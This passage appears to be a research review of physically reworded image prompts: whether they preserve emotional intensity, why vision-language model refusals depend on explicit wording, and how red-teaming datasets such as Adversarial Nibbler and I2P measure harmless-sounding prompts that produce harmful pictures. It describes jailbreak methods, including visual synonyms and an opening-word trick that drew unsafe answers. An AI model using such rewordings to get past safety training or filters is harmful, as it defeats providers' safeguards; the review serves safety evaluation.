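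### When people cannot tell what they are looking at

The most direct test is to damage a picture so that its surface features partly survive but viewers often can't tell what it shows. *Subjective Affective Responses to Natural Scenes Require Understanding, Not Spatial Frequency Bands* (Mastria, Codispoti and colleagues, 2024) did this with 90 photographs: 30 pleasant (babies and erotic couples), 30 neutral (scenes of daily life) and 30 unpleasant (attacks and injuries). It used five versions of each, from the coarsest, which kept only large patches of light and dark, like a very blurred photograph, to the finest, which kept only the smallest details.

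Fifteen people, 12 of them women and most in their early twenties, saw one version of each photograph, once, for 0.8 seconds. They rated its valence and arousal from 1 to 9 and then typed what they had seen. Two raters judged whether each description matched the type of scene, without knowing which version the participant had seen.

The researchers measured effects with partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

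When people described the scene correctly, the type of scene had a very large effect on their ratings, with a partial eta squared of 0.74 for arousal and 0.89 for valence. Partial eta squared is the variation in the ratings that goes with a factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the analysis leaves unexplained. Unpleasant scenes felt unpleasant and arousing whichever version people saw, with a few exceptions in the finest version.

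People made most of their mistakes on the coarsest and finest versions, so the researchers used those to compare correct descriptions with wrong ones. After a correct description, the type of scene still affected both arousal (0.49) and valence (0.62). After a wrong one, the type of scene had no statistically significant effect on either, so a blurred injury that the viewer did not recognise felt much like a blurred street scene.

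That result is less secure than the paper's title suggests. The effects after wrong descriptions were 0.13 for arousal and 0.08 for valence. Small samples inflate these figures, but both exceed the 0.06 that the researchers treated as a medium effect when planning the study. With 15 participants, they could easily have missed a modest reaction to unrecognised scenes. They also had few correct descriptions for comparison. In the coarsest and finest versions, participants identified unpleasant scenes only 18 times out of 180, and neutral ones 91 times out of 180.

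Earlier experiments that Mastria and colleagues summarise support the same conclusion by other methods. In one, researchers scrambled the positions of a picture's visual details while keeping the overall amounts of coarse and fine pattern. People could then only guess whether it showed a human or an animal. A brain response that normally distinguishes emotional pictures from neutral ones returned only when the researchers had reduced the scrambling enough for people to classify over 80% of pictures correctly. In another experiment, people judged what a picture showed about 120 milliseconds before they judged how it felt. Some studies report emotional reactions to pictures flashed too briefly to identify, but other researchers have often failed to replicate these results.

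Visual quality did affect how strongly people felt. Even when they described a scene correctly, they gave lower arousal ratings to the coarsest and finest versions than to the three in between (0.40). Average valence hardly changed (0.03). A degraded picture of a recognised scene can therefore be about as unpleasant but less arousing.

### What surface features add

Surface features correlate somewhat with emotional ratings. Redies and colleagues computed 13 properties of each picture that a program can measure without recognising what the picture shows, including average colour, symmetry, edge density and the balance of coarse and fine detail. Together, these properties explained between 6% and about 20% of the variation in valence and arousal, depending on the set of pictures. In IAPS, the figures were 6% for valence and 9% for arousal.

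Even these figures may overstate the surface's effect on viewers, because photographers may choose a style that suits the subject. Redies and colleagues describe an experiment that separates style from subject. A program could tell unpleasant pictures from neutral ones 70% of the time just from how much coarse and fine pattern they contained. But people's ratings stayed the same when the researchers swapped that information between the two groups, so the program was using a clue to the subject that people did not rely on.

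Other surface features do seem to affect people. *Distinct effects of contrast and color on subjective rating of fearfulness* reports that changing a scene's contrast or colour changed how fearful people rated it, though in different ways. Contrast affected how well people distinguished fearful scenes from others, perhaps because it makes the content easier to see. Colour did not affect that ability, but it changed how readily people called a scene fearful. The colour result looks more like an effect of the surface itself, and it is the best evidence here that physical wording could add some emotional force directly.

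None of these experiments used moving pictures, and a still image can only suggest motion. The closest evidence comes from studies, also summarised by Mastria and colleagues, of objects that differ in distance or seem to loom towards the viewer. Some bodily reactions, such as sweating, depend strongly on how imminent the object seems, while others depend almost entirely on what it is. Implied movement might therefore heighten a viewer's alarm at something they have recognised, but these studies do not settle whether it can alarm someone who has not recognised the object.

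### Linking a colour with a feeling is not the same as having it

Of the three, colour has the strongest case for carrying emotional meaning on its own. *Do we feel colours?* (Jonauskaite and Mohr, 2025) reviewed 132 articles published between 1895 and 2022, with 42,266 participants from 64 countries. People's associations were highly consistent. Of the 41 articles that tested yellow against specific emotions, 37 found a link with happiness. People also associated black with sadness and fear, and pink with love.

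Associations between colours and emotions hold across cultures, with local differences. In *The stability of colour-emotion associations across colour presentation modes and experimental settings*, Al-rasheed, Mohr and colleagues (2026) asked 873 Arabic speakers in Saudi Arabia to match 11 colours with 20 emotions. Their answers mostly followed the worldwide pattern, but 36% linked black with pride, which is unusual in Western samples.

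Some participants saw patches of colour and others only read the colours' names, but their answers were nearly identical, with a correlation of at least 0.92 between any two groups. People who read the names chose slightly stronger emotions, averaging 4.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.87 for patches. *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?* (Jonauskaite, Parraga and colleagues, 2020), a smaller comparison, found a correlation of 0.82, with purple as the exception. A prompt that mentions only colours therefore still carries emotion, because the word "red" has much the same associations as the colour.

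But nearly all of this research measured what people associate with a colour rather than what they feel when they see it. Someone can know that yellow stands for joy and feel no happier in a yellow room. Jonauskaite and Mohr found the few studies of colour's effect on felt emotion inconclusive.

The associations are also too broad to convey a particular scene. Red is associated with anger in most of the articles that tested it, but also with love and happiness, and the articles split almost evenly on whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. They agree only that it is arousing. In OpenAI's example of red liquid standing in for blood, viewers can't tell from the colour alone whether the picture should feel festive or horrifying. Content can also change how people feel about a colour. In one experiment that Jonauskaite and Mohr cite, pictures of unpleasant red things such as blood temporarily lowered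 people's liking for red, and pictures of pleasant ones such as berries raised it.

### Can a model predict the viewer's reaction?

To check whether rewording preserves emotional intensity, a tester might ask a VLM to rate the pictures instead of people. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well VLMs predict human ratings, using 692 pictures from IAPS, 504 from NAPS and 480 from LAI-GAI, a newer AI-generated set. Sixteen models first named the main emotion each picture would cause. Seven of them then rated how strongly an average person would feel various emotions. Each of these seven rated every picture 50 times on each scale, roughly matching the number of human raters, and the researchers averaged its answers.

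The table gives the average correlation between the seven models' ratings and people's. The last column shows how well two halves of the human raters agreed on arousal.

| Picture set | Valence | Fear | Disgust | Arousal | Arousal, people with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| NAPS | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.52 | not available |
| LAI-GAI | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

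The models were good at predicting whether a picture would feel pleasant or unpleasant, but much worse at predicting how strong the feeling would be (its arousal). This is partly because people also disagree about arousal, but the models still fell well short of the level of agreement between people. Nowicki and colleagues suggest that fear and disgust have reliable visual signs, whereas arousal depends more on context.

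A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still be consistently wrong. If people rate three pictures 2, 4 and 6 and a model rates them 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is two points too high every time. The models tended to overestimate people's reactions, and on the nine-point IAPS scale their arousal ratings were off by about two points on average. If a VLM rates two pictures as equally intense, that is therefore weak evidence that people would too.

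These results also help to show how much recognition contributes. The VLM's correlation of 0.84 for IAPS valence means that its predictions account for about 71% of the variation (the square of the correlation), while the 13 surface properties explained 6%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different selections of IAPS pictures and a better list of surface properties might explain more. Still, the gap is very large, and the obvious difference is that a VLM can recognise what a picture shows, such as a baby or an injury.

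Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash left 88 pictures unrated, including 58 from IAPS, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 left 34 unrated, all from IAPS. Nowicki and colleagues sometimes call these refusals, but they attribute them to content filtering in the companies' interfaces, so a separate filter probably blocked the pictures. The blocked pictures were probably among the more intense ones, and their absence may have affected the two models' scores. A newer model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 68.5% at naming the main emotion, and 71.8% when the researchers excluded the 58 IAPS pictures that had been blocked for Gemini-2.5-Flash. This suggests that the blocked pictures were also harder to judge.

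The three newer commercial models, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash, blocked nothing, not even the nude pictures in IAPS. Gemini-3-Flash, the only one of the three that rated the strength of emotions, reached a correlation of 0.74 for arousal on NAPS but only 0.39 on LAI-GAI. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

### Which kind of intensity can survive rewording

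Rewording a request removes most of its emotive wording and leaves only the loose associations of words such as "red". This can change the picture as well as the prompt. Alvarado (2025), in *Text-to-image models reveal specific color-emotion associations*, generated 672 pictures with a version of the open generator Stable Diffusion XL, using prompts such as "scared tree" that paired one of eight emotion words with one of 21 subjects. In the baseline comparison, high-arousal words produced pictures about 15 points darker on a 100-point scale than low-arousal words did. A user who leaves out "scared" may lose that darkness, but can get some of it back by asking for a dark picture.

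Physical wording can preserve a picture's striking look better than its other qualities. A user can request light, contrast, strong colour and rough texture without naming a forbidden subject. But these features have limited emotional force by themselves.

A picture made from a reworded prompt can also distress viewers, but only if they recognise the scene. Viewers normally don't know what the prompt said, so if a plain prompt and a reworded one both give a clear picture of the fallen cake, they should react in much the same way to both. If the reworded prompt produces a lampshade on the floor, viewers won't feel distress at a ruined cake, even if the generator drew the white ridges faithfully. A picture of red liquid that viewers take for blood should disturb them as blood would, because they respond to what they think they are seeing.

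A half-recognisable picture probably falls somewhere in between. Mastria and colleagues found that attacks and injuries were the hardest scenes for participants to identify. The researchers suggest this may be because of unusual body positions and missing body parts. Violent scenes may therefore lose more emotional force than others when the generator draws them imprecisely, but this is only a reasonable guess, because the study used filtered photographs rather than reworded prompts.

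None of the studies described here compared people's reactions to pictures made from plain prompts and from physical rewordings of the same scenes. Alvarado varied the wording of prompts but measured only the pictures' colours, and the psychologists altered pictures without using prompts. A direct test could use mildly unpleasant scenes, such as the fallen cake, and ask people who had not read the prompts to rate each picture and say what it showed. If the two sets of pictures got similar ratings only from people who recognised the scene, the emotional force would come from recognition rather than from the colours and textures.

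## Why does safety training react to wording more than to what is depicted?

A chat model or VLM learns to refuse from examples that often state the harm in plain words, so it may learn to refuse certain wording rather than certain content. Experiments fit this explanation, since VLMs refuse more reliably when the harm is in the text than when it is in a picture. But none of the experiments compared a plain request with a physical description of the same scene. A simpler possibility is that the model did not work out what the reworded request describes.

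### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, which teaches it about cakes, crimes and most other things people write about. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, describe how this last step often works for VLMs. The developer collects unsafe queries, each with an image and a refusal as the target answer, and a second set of ordinary queries that keeps the model useful. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make this quantity small:

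ℓᵤ(θ; Dᵤ) + γ ℓᵣ(θ; Dᵣ)

The first term measures how far the model is from giving the target refusals on the unsafe set, Dᵤ. The second measures how far it is from giving the target answers on the ordinary set, Dᵣ, and γ sets the second term's weight. If γ were zero, the model would train only on refusals and might learn to refuse everything. Some developers instead use pairs of answers and mark the refusal as the better one.

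The formula doesn't specify why a model should refuse. Suppose again that a provider forbids pictures of birthday cakes, and that every unsafe example contains the word "cake". A model could fit these examples perfectly by refusing whenever the text contains "cake", or by refusing whenever the picture would show one. The two rules differ only on requests like the white cylinder with its ring of lights, which the training set doesn't contain.

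Chen and colleagues found a model that had learned to rely partly on a query's opening word, which has even less to do with content. In VLGuard, a widely used safety training set, one word began over 80% of the safe queries, while another appeared only in unsafe ones. A version of the VLM LLaVA-1.5 trained on this data refused nearly all the unsafe queries as written. When the researchers rephrased them to begin with the word typical of safe queries, the model gave unsafe answers to 29%. It also refused some harmless queries that began with the other word.

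However, ordinary paraphrases without the telltale opening word had almost no effect on this model's refusals, presumably because they still contained the words for the harmful subject. The experiment did not test physical rewordings, which remove those words.

### Abilities that safety training never covered

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known account of why refusals fail on unfamiliar phrasing. It proposes two reasons for the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a safety-trained model do what it would normally refuse. One is competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model can have abilities that its safety training never covered because pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text.

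The main example of mismatched generalisation was a request written in a text encoding that large models had learned to decode. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions written this way, but their safety training probably included no examples of refusing them. Swapping a sensitive word for a synonym was a milder example. Prompts based on the two causes got past the models of 2023 on over 96% of the harmful requests tested. That figure is out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives almost the same explanation.

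Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also warned that making models larger without broadening safety training could worsen the mismatch, because a more capable model understands more kinds of request.

A physical rewording is an unusual case of mismatched generalisation because it is written in ordinary English, whereas encoded text looks unlike anything in a safety training set. Training sets probably contain many requests similar to a sentence about a white cylinder and some yellow lights, paired with helpful answers. The model may therefore have learned to answer such prompts, which is worse than having learned nothing about them.

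### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied how these two cases differ inside three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. The researchers compared the hidden state at the end of the user's instruction with the one at the end of the fixed formatting that follows it, just before the answer begins.

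At each position, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model had refused and of harmless requests that it had answered. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to, using cosine similarity:

s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of answered harmless)

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly had positive scores, like other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused mostly had negative scores. The pattern reversed at the end of the formatting that follows the instruction. The score at the earlier position therefore mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the score at the later position mainly reflects whether the model will refuse it.

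To check that these signals do different things, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the hidden states of a harmless request in the harmful direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same kind of shift can make a model refuse an ordinary harmless request.

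Safety training seems to change the refusal signal much more than the harmfulness signal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models, which had only their initial training, with their finished versions. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well in the base models as in the finished ones. But in all 18 pairs, when the prompt was harmful, one type of component pushed the output towards refusal words more strongly in the finished model than in the base model. The final quarter of the layers supplied 23% of that push in the typical base model and 64% in the typical finished one.

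Training therefore appears to connect refusal to a harmfulness signal the model already has. If the model learns this connection from plainly worded examples, the connection may work less well when the signal is faint or takes an unusual form. *HARC* (2026) also reports a separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for the two were close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that a model can lose much of its ability to write harmful content and still detect and explain harm.

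Zhao and colleagues found that under some jailbreaks, a model still represented the request as harmful but had only a weak refusal signal. Under persuasion, which rephrases a harmful request to make it more convincing, the models sometimes represented the request as harmless. A harmfulness score based on the models' hidden states caught 42% of successful persuasion prompts in Llama 2, 65% in Llama 3 and 75% in Qwen2, and the rest scored as harmless. Of the jailbreaks tested, persuasion is the closest to physical rewording, though the comparison is loose because persuasion adds arguments to a request while physical rewording removes names from it. The result gives some support to the view that rewording can prevent a model from recognising harm.

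Probes can also mislead researchers about what a model recognises. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy on familiar data. Accuracy fell below 45% on harmful prompts from other collections, and to zero in one case. When the team replaced the harmful content of some prompts with something innocent, such as baking bread, but kept the sentence structure, the probes still labelled 63% to 92% of them malicious. Paraphrasing these harmless prompts fixed most of the errors, so the probes had been relying heavily on phrasing. A probe trained on plain requests could make the opposite mistake on a reworded one, indicating that the model has not recognised the harm when it has.

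### What ten vision-language models refuse

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much refusal depends on the text and how much on the picture. They tested ten open VLMs from six families, ranging from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six of the models combine an existing language model with an image encoder, and the other four have handled both text and images from the start.

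The researchers tested 472 harmful aims from published benchmarks under eight image conditions and three types of query, for about 11,300 tests per model. The image was absent, blank, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, or the harmful request written as standard, handwritten or poster text. The query was an openly harmful request, a harmless one unrelated to the image, or a neutral one asking for the steps of the activity shown. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the main refusal rates.

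| Model | Harmful query, no image | Harmful query, harmful picture | Harmless query, harmful picture | Neutral query, harmful picture | Neutral query, harmful text as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 24.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
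| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 17.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 8.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

When the query was openly harmful, the image usually made little difference, and five models refused more than 90% of the time in every image condition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, refused 90.7% of harmful queries without an image but only 76.9% with a harmful one.

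When a harmful picture came with a harmless query, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. A harmful picture therefore rarely triggers a refusal by itself, which is mostly how a VLM should behave. The queries had nothing to do with the pictures, so the models were right to answer, and Li and colleagues count refusals here as over-refusal.

The neutral query is a better test because a full answer to it would explain how to do something harmful. Every model refused images of harmful text more often than harmful pictures. Refusal rates ranged across models from 61% to 100% for the text and from 10% to 93% for the pictures. The difference was 6 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 51 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

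Part of this difference may arise because text can state an aim, such as fraud, that is hard to show in a picture, so some models may have had less evidence of harm. However, four models refused about nine in ten of the harmful pictures under the neutral query. They can evidently refuse because of content that the query never names, so the failure is not inevitable in VLMs.

Li and colleagues then searched the language part of each model for safety neurons, which are single values in the network that help cause refusals. They found 48 to 130 per model for harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total, but at most nine for harmful pictures. Disabling the text neurons reduced refusals of openly harmful queries by an average of 43 percentage points, and refusals of harmful pictures under the neutral query by 20 points. Disabling the visual neurons changed refusals of openly harmful queries by about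 one point, while refusals of harmful pictures rose in some models and fell in others. So even when these models refuse because of a picture, they rely heavily on components that also handle harmful text. In some models, though, disabling the text neurons mainly removed stock phrases of refusal rather than the decision to refuse.

Li and colleagues also examined how many directions in the hidden states carry the safety signal. About five were enough for text, while pictures needed at least 50. But the five text directions did not account for most refusals in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Suppressing them lowered refusals by only 5 points, and suppressing 100 lowered them by 7. For pictures, the drop grew from 33 points with five directions to 53 with 50. The researchers take this to mean that visual safety is present in the model but spread out.

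The choice of data limits how far these results apply. The 472 aims were selected because models consistently refuse them in text, which makes text refusals look especially dependable. In the neuron search, a single dataset supplied over 80% of the harmful pictures.

Older safety benchmarks help explain how developers could have overlooked this dependence on text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, used a judge model to check four collections of harmful image-text pairs. In each, fewer than 1% of the pairs were unsafe only because of the image, so a model could do well by reading only the text. On one of these benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers 99.6% of the time after text-only safety training, and 99.9% after the best training that included images. When Hu and colleagues built a benchmark with harmless-looking text, text-only training did worse than training that included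 images.

### Did the models miss the harm?

A model that answers a query about a harmful picture may not have understood the picture. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open video models by measuring understanding and refusal separately. When a harmful video came with an openly harmful query, the models refused 53% of the time on average. When the same videos came with a harmless-looking query on the same topic, the refusal rate fell to 14% and the share of harmful answers rose from 36% to 48%.

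The models usually identified what the videos showed, with labelling accuracy ranging from 81% to 96% and averaging 91%. If labelling accuracy is a fair measure of recognition, failure to recognise a video could explain at most about 9 of the 48 percentage points of harmful answers. But a model could label a scene correctly without connecting it to a harmful use.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue more generally that VLMs recognise harm but fail to refuse. They used openly harmful text and studied what changed when they added an image. If h(I, T) is the hidden state for image I with text T, and h(T) is the state for the text alone, the shift that matters is

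s = (h(I, T) − h(T)) · d

Here d is the unit vector pointing from the average state of refused requests to the average state of harmful requests that the model answered. A large s means the image has moved the request towards the states in which the model answers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful requests that the model answered showed larger shifts than those it refused, and harmless requests showed almost none.

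Two findings suggest that the models had recognised the harm. Their hidden states differed between the harmful requests they answered and harmless requests, and many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. The warnings are good evidence, since a model is unlikely to add one if it has not recognised any harm in the request. The hidden states are weaker evidence because harmful and harmless prompts can differ in phrasing as well as in meaning, as Wang and colleagues found with probes.

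Wei, Li and colleagues kept the text openly harmful to separate the effect of the image from the effect of the wording. Earlier researchers had concluded that images stop VLMs from perceiving harm, but their tests moved the harmful aim from the text to the image, so either the new image or the new wording could have caused the failure. Because the text stays openly harmful, the main experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the wording changes. The team also tested some harmless-looking text, but in the shift measurements the images included harmful keywords, so the harm was still partly in words.

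Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, studied a case closer to a reworded scene. In what they call compositional harm, the image and the text are each harmless alone but harmful together. In one example, a very cold person asks where to put their hands to warm them fast, and the image shows an open fire. The model has to infer the danger from the combination, much as it would have to infer a cake from a cylinder, a ridged surface and a ring of lights.

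Without special training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave safe answers to 26% of such pairs and LLaVA-1.5-7B to 13%. Lee and colleagues then trained each model on 1,400 examples, half of them harmful combinations with a refusal as the target answer. The figures rose to 70% and 74% on pairs from a different collection. Both models therefore learned much of this behaviour from a small amount of suitable data, which fits the idea that ordinary safety training had not covered it. The results don't show whether the new training improved recognition, refusal or both.

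The audit's main finding is that a signal of harm inside a model need not control what the model does. Nine standard methods found directions in the hidden states that separated harmful combinations from harmless ones, in the best cases almost perfectly. But interfering with those directions either left the refusals in place or made the answers incoherent. Even randomly chosen directions separated the two groups better than chance, which suggests that the groups differed in many ways besides harmfulness. Finding a signal of harm in a model's hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the signal affects the model's behaviour.

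### From pictures to reworded text

These studies mostly compare harm in text with harm in pictures or video, whereas a reworded request can consist entirely of text. In both cases, the model has to infer a harm that the request doesn't name, so refusal should fail in both if it depends on explicit words. But a language model that reads about the cylinder and the lights may form much the same internal representation as it would from the word "cake". That representation might trigger a refusal through the same components as the word does, though none of these studies measured whether this happens.

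The rival explanation is that the model never works out that the description means "cake". As described earlier, language models are good at naming objects from definitions, but Xu and colleagues found signs that they are weaker on colour and texture. The persuasion results also show that rephrasing can make a harmful request look harmless to the model. A model might also reasonably answer because it considers the forbidden scene possible but unlikely.

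Developers would need different remedies for these failures. A model that misses the scene needs to get better at working out what a description would look like. One that recognises the scene but answers anyway needs training that connects recognition to refusal. The refusal rate alone can't show which problem a model has. If we assume that a model never refuses a scene it has not recognised, then

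P(refuse) = P(recognise) × P(refuse | recognise)

The last term is the probability that the model refuses once it has recognised the scene. In this invented example, two different failures produce the same result:

| Request | Recognises the scene | Refuses once it has recognised it | Refuses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Reworded, model often misses the scene | 40% | 95% | 38% |
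| Reworded, model recognises it but often answers | 95% | 40% | 38% |

To tell a failure to recognise the content from a failure to refuse it, a tester would need to measure recognition and refusal for the same requests. In one session, the model would receive the reworded request as a user would send it. In another, it would receive the same text with an instruction to say what the picture would show and whether the policy allows it. The tester would then compare the model's refusal rate for the reworded requests it had interpreted correctly with its refusal rate for plain requests. The test should also include harmless requests in the same physical language. Otherwise, a model that refused every description of a white cylinder would seem to have recognised the cake.

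Asking a model what a picture would show may prompt it to infer something it otherwise wouldn't, so this method could overestimate recognition. The tester could also examine the model's hidden states while it handles the original request, if this measure has first proved reliable on reworded prompts.

Researchers could test this without any harmful material by training an open model to refuse plainly worded requests for birthday cakes, then giving it reworded ones. They would know which wordings the training had covered, which outsiders rarely know about commercial models. If the model recognised that the reworded requests described cakes but drew them anyway, that would be direct evidence of mismatched generalisation. But a ban on cakes would not draw on what models learn about harm in general during pretraining, so the researchers would still need to repeat the test with a real policy and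 mild examples.

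## How often do harmless-sounding prompts lead to harmful pictures?

Published rates depend heavily on how researchers chose the prompts, how many pictures they made from each and who judged the results, so there is no single rate. When people looked for harmful pictures from the image generators of 2022 and 2023, harmless-sounding prompts produced many. There is much less evidence about products with current safeguards, and hardly any about prompts that describe only texture, motion and colour.

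### A contest for harmless-sounding prompts

The main public record is *Adversarial Nibbler*, a competition that Quaye and colleagues organised. Its first round ran from July to October 2023. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 made a submission. Participants used five image generators, DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, all now well out of date. For each prompt, the website showed up to 12 pictures in random order, without identifying the models. Participants could revise the prompt until a picture looked unsafe to them, then submit that picture with the prompt.

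The round produced over 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures with safety labels from classifiers. Participants submitted about 1,500 of these pairs, which also have detailed labels from the submitter and five professional raters.

The submissions are all successes, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Participants tried 12,087 different prompts and submitted 1,240, about one for every ten tried. But each attempt could produce a dozen pictures, and participants often revised earlier prompts. One participant tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied 37% of the submitted pairs. Quaye and colleagues analysed only a random sample of that person's work and advise against using the dataset to compare models.

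Participants said they had used a visual synonym in 14% of submissions. In another 11% they reported an unsafe combination of safe concepts, the label that best fits a reworded scene. For half of the submissions they reported no particular strategy. The raters often disagreed with these labels:

| Strategy | Pairs, according to participants | Pairs, according to at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|
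| Visual synonym | 210 | 87 |
| Unsafe combination of safe concepts | 164 | 1 |

Raters could evidently recognise some visual synonyms, but they almost never agreed that a prompt combined safe things in an unsafe way. The label may have been unclear to them, or the combination may have been obvious only to the person who wrote the prompt. Either way, the dataset doesn't give a reliable count of reworded scenes. The organisers read participants' explanations and found that some had described a scene visually while avoiding the usual trigger words, but they didn't report how many.

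The results also reflect sexual content more than violence. Participants labelled 55% of the submitted pictures sexually explicit and 21% violent or graphic.

### Who decides that a prompt sounds harmless?

The contest asked for safe prompts that produced unsafe pictures, but many entries didn't qualify, judging by the raters' labels. Quaye and colleagues counted a prompt or picture as safe if at least three of the five raters called it safe, and as unsafe otherwise. By that rule, 52% of the prompts were safe and 71% of the pictures were unsafe. Based on their figures, about 470 of some 1,520 pairs (31%) combined a safe prompt with an unsafe picture.

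The organisers also ran text classifiers over the prompts and image classifiers over the pictures. The text classifiers caught 31% of the prompts that the raters considered unsafe, while the image classifiers caught 86% of the unsafe pictures. For the 111 pairs in which at least two raters saw a visual synonym, the figures were 34% for text and 76% for images. The image classifiers caught over 99% of the unsafe pictures with sexual content, but 59% of those with violence.

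Quaye and colleagues conclude that people notice clues in a prompt's context that classifiers miss. That is plausible, but their comparison may exaggerate how much better people are at recognising a harmful request from its wording alone. The classifiers had only the text, whereas the raters judged each picture before its prompt. The picture was still on the page when they judged the prompt, blurred unless they chose to reveal it. Someone who has just seen a birthday cake would read a sentence about a white cylinder and small yellow lights differently. The raters were also less consistent about prompts than about pictures.

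Text classifiers also differ widely in how many prompts they rate as safe. Perspective API, a tool for scoring abusive language in online comments, rated 99.7% of the submitted prompts as safe. The organisers' own set of classifiers rated 77% as safe, and a classifier trained on Reddit posts to detect inappropriate text rated 46% as safe. A researcher's choice of classifier could therefore greatly change which prompts are selected as "harmless-sounding".

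### Prompts that people had already typed

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced an older dataset, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). It contains 4,703 prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. They found the prompts by searching a public archive of prompts and pictures for 26 terms related to subjects such as violence and hate. The search matched these terms to the pictures, so a prompt could enter the dataset because of the picture it had produced, even if its wording was mild.

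The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards to generate ten pictures from each prompt. Two image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures as inappropriate, and the share ranged from 34% to 52% across the seven subject categories. Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and a prompt's toxicity score was only weakly related to the share of its pictures flagged.

In the competition, Perspective API passed 98.5% of the prompts, while the raters objected to almost half of them. The API was built to detect abusive comments, and a calm, factual request for a violent picture might contain no abuse. Its pass rate therefore doesn't show that 98.5% of the prompts sounded harmless, and its toxicity scores are probably a poor guide to what an image generator will draw.

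In their competition report, *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) checked the same prompts against a list of 800 words banned by Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The list would have blocked 34% of the prompts. The share blocked would have been almost four times as high for sexual prompts as for hateful ones, because most of the banned words concerned sex.

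About 1,100 of the prompts that the list would have passed, or roughly 35%, were at least 50% likely to produce an inappropriate picture. That share is not a direct measure of how often clean wording leads to harmful pictures, because some of these prompts contained misspelled banned words, or close relatives of banned words that were missing from the list, and a human reader would have noticed many of them. Roughly one in ten concerned public figures, often in pictures that were objectionable only because of who was in them. The test also combined Midjourney's word list with pictures from Stable Diffusion, so its results don't show what users of either product would have experienced.

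Brack and colleagues concluded that a list of banned words is at best the first step in a larger system. Their evidence supports that well, but we can learn little from it about physical rewording, because many prompts passed for simpler reasons.

### How to build a success rate

One test can produce several success rates. Suppose a tester sends 100 reworded requests for a forbidden birthday cake. The prompt filter passes 80 of them, and the generator makes one picture for each. Twenty pictures show a cake, and the output check stops 15 of those. The tester could report that 80% of the requests passed the filter, 25% of the generated pictures showed a cake, 20% of the requests produced a picture of a cake, or 5% of the requests resulted in such a picture reaching the user. All four figures are correct, but only the last measures the whole product, including the output check.

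The choice of prompts can change the result even more. If the tester first tries all 100 requests on a generator and keeps only the 20 that produced a cake, a second test on the same generator may well give a rate close to 100%. Selecting prompts this way is reasonable for comparing safeguards, because a prompt that never produces a cake can't show whether a safeguard stops cakes. But the resulting rate describes only requests that had already worked.

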